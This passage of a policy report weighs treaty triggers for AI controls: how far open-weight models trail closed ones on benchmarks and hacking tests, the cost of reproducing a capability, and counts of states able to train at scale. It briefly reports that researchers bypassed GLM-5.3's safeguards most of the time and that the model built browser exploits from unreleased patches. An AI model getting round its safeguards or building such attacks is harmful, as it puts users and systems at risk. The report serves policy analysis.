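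The 5 per cent rule makes the lag look short. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point rise takes almost seven months. Epoch's stricter rule, which requires a higher estimated score, gives a lag of six months, much closer to that figure. Noisy measurement also makes the 5 per cent rule easier to satisfy, as it does for any test based on the lack of a significant difference, so a treaty should use the stricter rule.

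Epoch AI's tests of particular skills show longer lags. Its *Open-weight models* lists a furniture test that uses 60 photos from three IKEA builds. The top score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and open models trailed by about seven months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking skills, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

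In July 2026, AISI tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on long simulated attacks. One of these was the 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours and which AISI later used to test Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, but on the long attack it matched only a model released almost seven months earlier. Overall, AISI found that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

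Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different open models at different times, but estimates still differ when everyone tests the same models. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated lags from Artificial Analysis's general index. The table below compares these lags with the official results for two models.

| Comparison | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
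| yaroslavvb, general index | 3.4 months | 2.2 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
| CAISI, hacking | 4 months | No figure |
| CAISI, overall capability | 6 months | 8 months |
| AISI, long simulated attack | Just under 7 months | More than 7 months |

The general index puts DeepSeek V4 Pro closer to the frontier than GLM-5.2, while the official tests put it further away.

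One likely reason is that developers prepare their models for popular public tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that open models caught up with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in 8.5 months on a selection of well-known benchmarks. On a different set of tasks, the essay *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that they had still not caught up after 11 months. Developers are also unlikely to train models for furniture assembly, which may be why the lag there is longer than on Epoch's general index.

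### Naming one domain

Even a clause that names hacking instead of general capability may not be precise enough. If controls tightened once open models were within six months of the frontier at hacking, GLM-5.2 would have met that condition on AISI's short tasks but not on the long attack.

Hacking skills have not been shown to spread consistently more slowly than general ability. Epoch's figures seem to suggest that they do, with a lag of six to seven months in hacking and four months overall, but the four-month figure comes from the lenient rule. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall.

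If the parties fear attacks on hospitals or power grids, long simulations are closer to what they fear than short exercises are. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. That uncertainty matters less for a treaty, since the attack fails either way. AISI also warns that its results don't extend to other capabilities, so a clause about biological weapons would need separate tests.

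A clause can also depend on whether an open model has a particular ability, regardless of how far behind it is. This is probably the better test for a dangerous skill. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it in April. That is compatible with the lag of six to seven months that Epoch reports, because two models can share an ability without being equally good at it.

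### Parity that lasted seven weeks

The lag also changes a lot over time. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, matched the best closed model on Epoch's index until OpenAI released o1-mini seven weeks later. By December, the best open model was 9.8 months behind on the index that yaroslavvb used. A treaty body that measured the lag only once, in August 2024, would have found none, just before the lag became the longest on that record.

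Cloutier and colleagues think the gap between closed and open models moves in cycles. A closed developer finds a new way to improve its models and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. They find that in each new cycle, open models have taken about half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model. This finding rests on only three cycles and on benchmarks they chose partly by taste. The latest catch-up took 4.8 months if the cycle began with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, but six months if it began with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

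If the cycles continue, a short lag reflects how recently somebody made a breakthrough as much as how well capability spreads. Requiring two consecutive half-yearly readings would have screened out the 2024 parity. Averaging over several years would have too, but an average would respond slowly if open models caught up permanently.

### What an open release proves

People cite open releases as evidence of three different facts: that every country with the hardware to run the model can use a capability, that a particular developer can produce it, or that many states can produce it.

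The evidence for access is strong. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, using about $1,000 of computing for each. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get round the safeguards Z.ai had added between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Open models can also be cheap to run. At advertised prices, one attempt at AISI's long attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

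A release is weaker evidence of who can produce such models. It shows that the developer could make this one, though perhaps with help from the outputs of a stronger foreign model. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it saw a sign that China's industry was deepening, with more Chinese companies reaching the open-weight frontier. But additional capable companies in the same country do not increase the number of capable states.

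The release of a model's weights is not evidence that any state other than the developer's can produce such a model. A state that downloads the weights does not acquire the data, chips or people that produced them. It can use the model and train it further for a particular purpose, which takes much less compute than training a new one. It may also learn something about how to build one. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot published a detailed technical report and three pieces of training software with Kimi K3's weights. These materials make production easier mainly for states that already have a large number of chips.

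Which of these facts matters depends on what the trigger does legally. If the parties would tighten controls to prevent misuse, they should measure access, because an attacker doesn't need to know how to train a model. Access is also enough to show that an export ban on similar models has become futile, but it doesn't show that a ceiling on training has. Fifty countries running copies of Kimi K3 would not show that any of them could build a better model, or justify giving them seats on a governing council as producers of frontier AI.

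### The hardware needed to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot stores most of them in a four-bit format, or half a byte each, which comes to about 1.4 terabytes (TB). The download is 1.56 TB because the format needs extra numbers and parts of the model use higher precision. To run the model at a useful speed, the owner has to hold all of this in the memory of AI chips, with room for the text the model is working on.

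| Chips | Combined memory | Enough for Kimi K3? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 Nvidia H200s | 1.13 TB | No |
| 16 Nvidia H200s | 2.26 TB | Yes |
| 8 Nvidia B300s | About 2.3 TB | Yes |

Twelve H200 chips are just enough to hold Kimi K3's weights, but these chips usually come in servers of eight, so the practical minimum is two servers. The user report *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes a working two-server installation. *Kimi K3* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, also gives two servers for H200s. According to the cloud company Thunder Compute, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving the model to the public.

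Sixteen H200s cost somewhat more than $500,000. Almost any government, many companies and some criminal groups could afford that. Getting the chips may be harder, especially if export controls or the treaty restrict sales. A state without them can rent access to Kimi K3 from a foreign provider, but the provider can end that access, so the state is not much better off than with a closed model.

The number of chips that counts as access depends on the use. A hacking group might need to run only one copy of the model, but a government offering it to millions of people would need far more than 64 chips.

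The same sixteen chips would take far longer to train a model than to start running one. H200s calculate about as fast as H100s, so sixteen would take roughly two years to perform 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, an earlier and smaller model than Kimi K3. An owner of two servers could start using Kimi K3 within days, but would need more than eleven years to train Kimi K2.5.

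Smaller models gradually lower the hardware barrier. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year, so someone who cannot run the largest open model would get similar abilities later from a smaller one. The treaty body should therefore look for the smallest open-weight model that has the capability in question, because its size determines how many countries and groups can use that capability.

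### Dependence on a few companies

Few releases matter for this measure. Of the 324 open-weight models that yaroslavvb tracked up to June 2026, only 23 were better than every earlier one. The recent ones among those 23 came mainly from four Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax.

A single release can change the measured spread of frontier capability worldwide. Before Kimi K3, American officials and company leaders took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). After the release, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the gap was down to "a matter of weeks", the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce reported. Cloutier and colleagues scored Kimi K3 above Anthropic's Fable 5 on their benchmarks, although they still preferred Fable 5 for their own work. If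 a treaty had used such a general score as its trigger, a Beijing start-up could have changed every member's obligations by publishing the model's weights, even though the model was well behind at hacking.

A decision not to publish weights can affect the open-weight lag just as much. Meta, which had made the leading open model in 2024, withheld the weights of its new model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Epoch AI gives Muse Spark an ECI of 155.1. At the time, the best open-weight models scored no more than 150, which closed models had reached eight months earlier with GPT-5. Closed models had reached Muse Spark's level only two months earlier. Publishing the weights would have cut the open-weight lag from eight months to two without changing anyone's technical ability.

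Chinese companies might also stop publishing their models, or their government might make them stop. Transformer argued in *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* that China would not publish its models forever. It expected Chinese models to become dangerous within about six months and the government to then intervene, because an open model with advanced hacking skills would threaten China too. GLM-5.3 arrived the next month with those skills, and Z.ai still published it, but delayed the release and gave safety as a reason. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed that no Chinese developer had publicly done this before.

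If the leading companies stopped publishing model weights, the measure would not change even as other states continued to develop closed models. A treaty could itself cause this, because companies that obeyed a ceiling on training would have no newly trained models above it to publish. Any model above the ceiling that was published later would have to come from a developer outside the treaty, from a breach, or from training that predated the ceiling.

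An open-weight release is good evidence that a capability has become available, but the lack of one is hardly evidence that the capability hasn't spread. The trigger clause could therefore treat an open-weight model as sufficient to meet the condition, at least where access is what matters, but it should never require one.

### Which models count as open

Moonshot calls Kimi K3 "open weight", while Lv's article calls it "open-source". Which term a treaty uses could decide whether a provision takes effect. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes open-source models as those whose code, parameters and training data are all freely available. Few of the strongest downloadable models would qualify, because their developers rarely publish training data.

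Licences add further conditions. Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required very large commercial users to display the model's name. The Kimi K3 licence, which Willison quotes, is stricter. Companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million in any twelve months, including their affiliates' earnings, must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

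Even careful record-keepers have trouble classifying licence terms. Epoch AI sorts open weights into unrestricted, restricted-use and non-commercial. It classed Kimi K2 as restricted-use but lists Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted, although K2.6 also has Moonshot's modified licence, according to Wafer AI's *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4*, a converted copy of the model. Kimi K2.6 was the highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch's May table, so if a treaty clause counted only unrestricted models, the result could have depended on how Epoch classified it.

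A model's licence matters little for a security treaty. It affects which companies can build a business on the model, and so how quickly the model spreads through the economy, but an intelligence agency or a criminal group can ignore it. The clause should count any model whose complete weights a member of the public can download without individual approval, whatever the licence allows. This would include stolen weights that somebody had posted online. A clause about misuse should cover them because they are as useful to an attacker as weights the developer chose to publish.

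## The cost of reproducing a frontier capability

A cost trigger would change a treaty's restrictions once reproducing a named capability costs less than a stated sum. For example, a limit might change when a newcomer could train a model as good as GPT-5 for under $20 million. Unlike an open-weight release, which shows who can use an existing model, the cost of reproduction indicates who could afford to build an equivalent, whether or not the original developer publishes anything.

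The right cost threshold depends on whom the parties worry about. Only governments and large companies could pay $500 million, but many universities and some criminal groups could pay $5 million. The parties would still need a benchmark or a practical test to define the capability, so a cost trigger has all the problems of benchmarks as well as its own.

### The price of one training run

The usual estimate multiplies the chip time that a training run needs by the price of that time:

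*cost* = *C* / (*F* × *u* × 3,600) × *p*

*C* is the training compute in FLOP, and *F* is the chip's top speed in operations per second. The utilisation, *u*, is the share of that speed the developer achieves, and *p* is the hourly price of one chip. Dividing by 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second at the precision usual in training, or about 4 × 10^14 at 40 per cent utilisation. At that rate, the run would need about 4 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $8 million at $2 per chip-hour.

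Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the same formula with more cautious inputs. They assumed utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent because they were studying Chinese companies that train on the H800, an export version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. They put the price at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. With those ranges, Kimi K2.5 could have cost between $7 million and $33 million for the same number of operations.

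Reinforcement learning widens the range further. The model spends much of this stage generating attempts at tasks, which uses the chips less fully than ordinary training does. Denain and Wu put utilisation during this stage at 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. Developers rarely publish how much reinforcement learning they do, but if it made up a tenth of Kimi K2.5's operations and ran at 10 per cent utilisation, the cost would rise from $8 million to about $10.5 million.

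### The argument over DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024, DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Many people compared this with the billions that OpenAI had raised by the time it released GPT-4, a model that V3 probably surpassed. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* cited the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who argued in response that V3's full cost was much higher. The article added that DeepSeek had the easier job, because the field had advanced a long way since GPT-4 and imitating is easier than going first.

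The two sides were estimating different costs. DeepSeek's figure was a fair price for one successful training run on rented chips, but DeepSeek had stated that it left out earlier research and experiments, so it did not cover the full cost of becoming a company that could carry out such a run.

The same confusion arose a year later, when news reports said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K2 Thinking for $4.6 million. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied that the number was not official and that the cost was hard to quantify because a major part of it was research and experiments (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*). The formula gives $5.8 million, using Epoch's compute estimate and the assumptions of the Kimi K2.5 example, so the reported number was about right for the final run alone.

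### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is the computing that developers use before the final run to test ideas at small scale, generate training data and train models that they never release. MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, which let Denain and Wu compare it with OpenAI's.

| Company | Period | Spending on research computing | Share spent on final runs |
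|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

If Moonshot's share was in this range, an $8 million run would correspond to $36 million to $84 million of research computing. The shares are rough. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's final-run spending is an estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Z.ai's total covers rented computing but not the hardware it owns.

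Staff can cost more than the final training run. Junior researchers earn about $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek and about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A hundred of them would cost $10 million to $20 million a year at the Chinese rate and $35 million at the American one, so a treaty clause would have to specify whose wages to use. OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

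Estimating the cost from rental prices also assumes that the state can rent chips, but a state under export controls may have to buy its own. To finish 4 million chip-hours in three months, it would need about 1,840 H100s, which would cost around $57 million at 2025 prices. The state would keep the chips, so $57 million overstates the cost of the one model, but it would have to pay the full amount up front.

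The clause need not count everything the original developer spent. A follower can skip experiments that the leader has already shown to be dead ends, so the cost of reproducing a capability should lie between the cost of the final run and the full cost of the original. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore spend a larger share of their research computing on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai hardly does, and Denain and Wu regard three companies as too few to settle the question. Even MiniMax spends more than three quarters of its research computing on work other than final runs.

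Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of this spending presumably goes to serving customers, which a state that only wanted to reproduce a capability would not have to do.

### Rising costs for new models, falling costs for old abilities

According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training run to date cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023, adjusted for inflation. Epoch AI finds that the compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. These figures describe the cost of advancing the frontier.

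A treaty body would need to know the cost of matching a capability that already exists. This cost falls over time, and the invention of reasoning models in 2024 shows how suddenly it can fall. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which they call pre-training, and then improve it with reinforcement learning and other post-training methods. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)* estimates that OpenAI spent about $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could have produced an equally good model from $20 million of pre-training. OpenAI's total costs did not necessarily fall, because the new methods also required more experiments.

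"The cost of frontier AI" is too vague for a treaty, because the cost of matching the current frontier keeps rising while the cost of matching a particular model, such as GPT-5, falls. A clause that takes effect when the cost drops below a set amount might never do so if it refers to the current frontier, but almost certainly will eventually if it refers to GPT-5.

Epoch's May 2026 table seems to show a large drop in the compute needed to match a frontier model. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, which came out six months earlier and used an estimated 86 times as much compute. The last column below applies the assumptions from the Kimi K2.5 example to each model.

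| Model | Released | ECI | Compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence in the compute | Cost of final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | $690 million |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 145.8 | 4.8 × 10^24 | Likely | $7 million |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | $92 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | $8 million |

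The other two rows suggest that an 86-fold saving in just over six months, equivalent to a fall in compute of about 3,000-fold a year, is not typical. Alibaba released Qwen3-235B within weeks of Grok 4 and came within two points of its score using about a hundredth of the compute. A month after Grok 4's release, GPT-5 beat it with about an eighth of the compute. Most of the 86-fold difference therefore existed around the time Grok 4 was released, most likely because xAI trained it inefficiently, as Epoch AI suspects. Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's compute, though it scored slightly lower.

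The figure for Grok 4 is uncertain because Epoch AI inferred it from xAI's disclosures about Grok 3 and from assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning as it had for Grok 3, but xAI has published neither number.

Epoch also estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. Dividing the estimated operations by the hours gives a utilisation of about 57 per cent, well above Denain and Wu's range and far above what they assume for reinforcement learning, so at least one of the numbers is probably wrong. Even if xAI used only a fifth of the estimated compute, Grok 4 would still have taken 17 times as much as Kimi K2.5, so it clearly took more. But a treaty body could not base a determination on a ratio that might be 17 or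 86.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers use the term algorithmic progress for the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Despite the name, much of it comes from better training data. The best-known estimate, from a 2024 paper by Ho and other researchers, is that the pre-training compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimated a similar rate, 3.5-fold a year, by comparing models in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families.

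Work on more recent models gives much higher figures. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each capability level, it identified the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them to see how quickly the compute requirement fell. The Rosetta Stone paper by Ho and colleagues, which set out the ECI, tried several methods on its own data.

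| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for a given capability |
|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3-fold |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, Rosetta Stone paper | 6-fold by the main method, 10-fold and 20-fold by others |
| MIRI, median across capability levels | 16-fold |
| MIRI, weighted average across capability levels | 60-fold |

MIRI expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 per cent range of 2-fold to 200-fold. In February 2026, Epoch AI's review gave a guess of 10-fold, with an 80 per cent range of 2-fold to 50-fold, and acknowledged that the guess could easily change.

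The higher figures are more relevant to a cost trigger because MIRI studied what such a trigger would measure, the cost of catching up with an existing capability level. But fitting a line to a few models can give absurd results. GPT-5 followed Grok 4 by a month with several times less compute, and Epoch AI calculated that this pair alone would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, each year. MIRI's median is less sensitive to such outliers than its average. The discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also cites three capability levels with no Grok models where the compute needed still fell 16-fold to 26-fold a year.

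At least one statistical model assumes that all companies have equally good methods on any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower. All the estimation methods also treat a higher benchmark score as a real gain in capability, and they generally ignore the compute used to build any stronger model whose outputs the developer trained on.

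The savings may also depend on the size of the run. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000, although the researchers ran no experiments near that scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that saves a factor of two at 10^15 FLOP and a factor of 1,000 at 10^25. A small laboratory would gain much less from it than a frontier company would. If much progress is of this kind, an average rate overstates how quickly training becomes affordable for the actors with the smallest budgets.

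Developers also publish efficiency figures, but these are hard to convert into the compute needed to reproduce a capability. Moonshot said that Kimi K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. That figure measures how much the model improved for a given amount of compute, not how much compute it needed to reach a given level.

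The disagreement could shift the date of a treaty trigger by years. Suppose the parties set a threshold of $10 million for a capability that costs $500 million today, and that chip prices stay the same. If the cost fell threefold a year, the trigger would take effect after about three and a half years. At tenfold it would take 20 months, and at 50-fold one year. The compute limits in MIRI's draft treaty have the same problem. Scher and colleagues assume a hundredfold fall over four years, but at MIRI's later figure of 20-fold a year, it would take about 18 months.

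### The price of using a model

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. This much-quoted figure covers the cost of using a model to answer the benchmark's questions, but not the cost of training the model.

The compute needed to train a model can rise while the compute needed to run it falls. By BIS's formula, training takes 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training data, but generating one token of text takes about 2*N*. A developer that halves the parameters and trains on three times the data will halve the compute needed for each answer but use 50 per cent more for training. Companies with many customers have good reason to do this.

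Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, and they vary widely by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier findings that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. After limiting the data to open models and adjusting for cheaper hardware, it estimates that better algorithms account for about a threefold fall a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with Epoch's older finding that the training compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which is also about threefold a year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first figure comes from running models and the second from training them.

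A treaty body that confused the price of using a model with the cost of training one would make large errors. A capability that cost $500 million to train would seem to cost $38 million a year later if costs fell 13-fold, but $167 million if they fell threefold. The price of use does belong in a treaty clause about how many people can afford to run a dangerous model that is already available.

### How falling costs strain controls

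In August 2026, the American research organisation RAND published *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), which presents an economic model of a regime that tries to keep a dangerous capability from untrustworthy actors. Each actor compares what the capability is worth to it with what it would cost to acquire. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, but the regime will still tolerate only a limited number of them, so enforcement has to stop the rest.

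Suppose, hypothetically, that five actors would pay at least $500 million for a capability, 20 would pay at least $50 million and 200 would pay at least $5 million, and that the regime can tolerate ten actors having it. If the capability costs $500 million, the regime has nobody to stop. It has to stop ten actors if the cost falls to $50 million, and 190 if it falls to $5 million. The same rules therefore become far harder to enforce as the cost falls.

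In this model, export controls and similar tools delay actors by raising the cost of acquisition, and the delay is shorter when that cost is falling faster. A control that doubles the cost delays every actor by about seven and a half months if costs fall threefold a year, but by less than three months if they fall 20-fold. Sytsma advises governments to use the delay to protect the other things an attacker needs, since these may stay scarce after the models become common. For a biological weapon, they might include laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA. Regimes can also last longer if their enforcement costs grow slowly as the number of actors to watch increases.

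Controls can still work when training costs fall. Sytsma finds that a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. A clause that lifted all controls as soon as training became cheap would therefore end them too early in some cases. If the parties adopt the RAND model's reasoning, they should respond to a fall in cost by strengthening enforcement and protecting the other inputs before they consider lifting controls.

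An actor compares the costs of acquiring a capability, and training a model is only one way to acquire it. A treaty body that looked only at training costs could report that a capability was out of reach when a model that had it was already free to download.

### Cost against the four tests

The cost of reproducing a capability is a fairly good basis for a trigger, at least where the parties fear misuse by poorer actors, because it indicates who could obtain the capability better than a benchmark gap does. But a government that can easily afford $8 million may be unable to get chips, or may have nobody who has ever trained a large model, which is a reason to also count the states that have the hardware.

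A threshold in money keeps its meaning as training methods change. If developers move from pre-training to reinforcement learning, or adopt a new kind of chip, the parties can still total the cost. They would have to state the threshold in constant prices, as Poleg does. They would also have to watch for the treaty's own effect on chip prices, since restrictions on sales could make chips more expensive for outsiders while restrictions on training made them cheaper for members. Companies and governments can easily change a reported cost by including or leaving out salaries, subsidies and failed experiments.

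Outsiders cannot observe the cost directly. For a published model, they can estimate the compute from the model's size and training data if the developer discloses both, but they must then guess the hardware utilisation and the price of compute. For closed models, they often cannot estimate even the compute. The best evidence on total costs so far has come from the disclosures companies make when they list their shares, which a state laboratory will never have to make.

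Hostile governments would therefore find cost easy to dispute. For Kimi K2.5, the assumed utilisation and price change the estimate almost fivefold, and the choice of which costs to include changes it by up to another tenfold. A government that wanted the trigger to take effect could make a respectable argument for $7 million, and its opponent could make one for $80 million.

The parties could remove much of the dispute by agreeing on fixed values in advance, such as 40 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour, and counting only the final run. The formula would then just multiply compute by a constant. A threshold of $20 million would mean the same as one of about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the drafters might as well state the threshold in FLOP. The clause would take effect when a developer had demonstrably reached the named capability with less than that amount of compute. This resembles the floating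 threshold in BIS's AI Diffusion Rule, except that BIS let exporters estimate what public methods would require. Requiring an actual model delays the trigger but gives the parties something to inspect.

Such a clause would ignore cheaper chips and the cost of experiments, so it would be a poor guide to what a newcomer would pay. The parties could still use full cost estimates, with their wide ranges, to decide how often to review the treaty. If the estimates suggested that small groups might be able to afford to reproduce a dangerous capability in one to four years, a review every three years would be too slow.

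## Counting the states able to train at a given scale

A government with $20 million to spend on a training run still has to obtain the chips, and most of the world's AI chips are in a few countries. A treaty could therefore base its trigger on the number of states able to train at a given scale instead of on the cost of training. For example, the trigger might take effect once three states outside the agreement can train a model at 10^25 FLOP.

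A count is easy to explain, and the parties can argue about it one state at a time. It is also relevant to concerns about third countries. Scher and colleagues expect that if the US and China stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next-closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. The difficulty is deciding what makes a state "able".

### Trained, territory and access

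A treaty body could count states in at least three ways:

- The trained count covers states whose developers have completed a run at the scale.
- The territory count covers states with enough chips on their soil, whoever owns them.
- The access count covers states whose government or companies own or rent enough chips anywhere in the world.

A state can meet one test for being counted and fail another. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters that it had trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the 6*ND* formula, the training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The institute rented the chips from Amazon, so the United Arab Emirates (UAE) counts as having trained a model at the 10^24 FLOP scale, although doing so required no chips in the country.

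The counts differ even more when data centres have foreign owners or tenants. The Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that it will operate with American partners. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user. The right-hand column below shows an invented case in which a Chinese developer rents a data centre in Malaysia from a Singaporean company.

| Count | Stargate UAE | Malaysian site, Singaporean owner, Chinese tenant |
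|---|---|---|
| Trained | United States, if OpenAI completes a run there | China, if the tenant completes a run there |
| Territory | UAE | Malaysia |
| Access | UAE and United States | Singapore and China |

Each site could add two or three different states to the total, depending on a definition that most readers of the treaty would skip.

These mismatches are common. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where companies in the AI supply chain have their headquarters with where they operate. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one of the activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a company's headquarters nor its operations in a country show that the government controls the activity. *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, also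 separates the compute on a country's territory from the nationality of the companies that own it, and considers who supplies the chips. If only states with domestically designed chips counted, hardly any besides the US and China would qualify.

The count of states that have already trained a model at the given scale is the hardest to dispute, because there is a model to examine. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) already provides this count for models above 10^23 FLOP, assigning each model to the country of its main developer. But a state is added only after it has trained such a model, when the parties may have wanted warning beforehand, and secret models are missed.

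The territory count is better for a clause that lifts a limit because outsiders have made it futile. A state that rents chips in a member country needs that member's permission. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* would put those chips under monitoring, and *If Anyone Builds It* suggests the parties could also ban such rentals to non-members. Chips on a non-member's soil are harder for the parties to control, even if a foreign company owns them, because the host government can seize the building that houses them. A clause meant to give early warning should use the access count as well, since renting is the fastest way for a newcomer to start.

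### The chips and power that a run needs

The number of chips follows from the size of the run, the useful speed of each chip and the time allowed:

*chips* = *C* / (*s* × *t*)

*C* is the training compute, and *s* is set here at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the rate an H100 achieves at 40 per cent utilisation. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in that time, and a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 320 H100s.

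The power needed for a given amount of computing depends on which chips the state has. Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis that is the world's largest AI data centre, has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s and 1,246 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI. That is 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Huawei's chips at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, need about 2.1 kilowatts for the same computing, based on figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

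| Training run | H100-equivalents for 90 days | Power at Colossus 2's efficiency | Power at Horinger's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.3 MW | 0.7 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 3 MW | 7 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 27 MW | 67 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 160,000 | 140 MW | 340 MW |

Cooling and other equipment add another 20 to 50 per cent. The bottom row matches the size of the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4.

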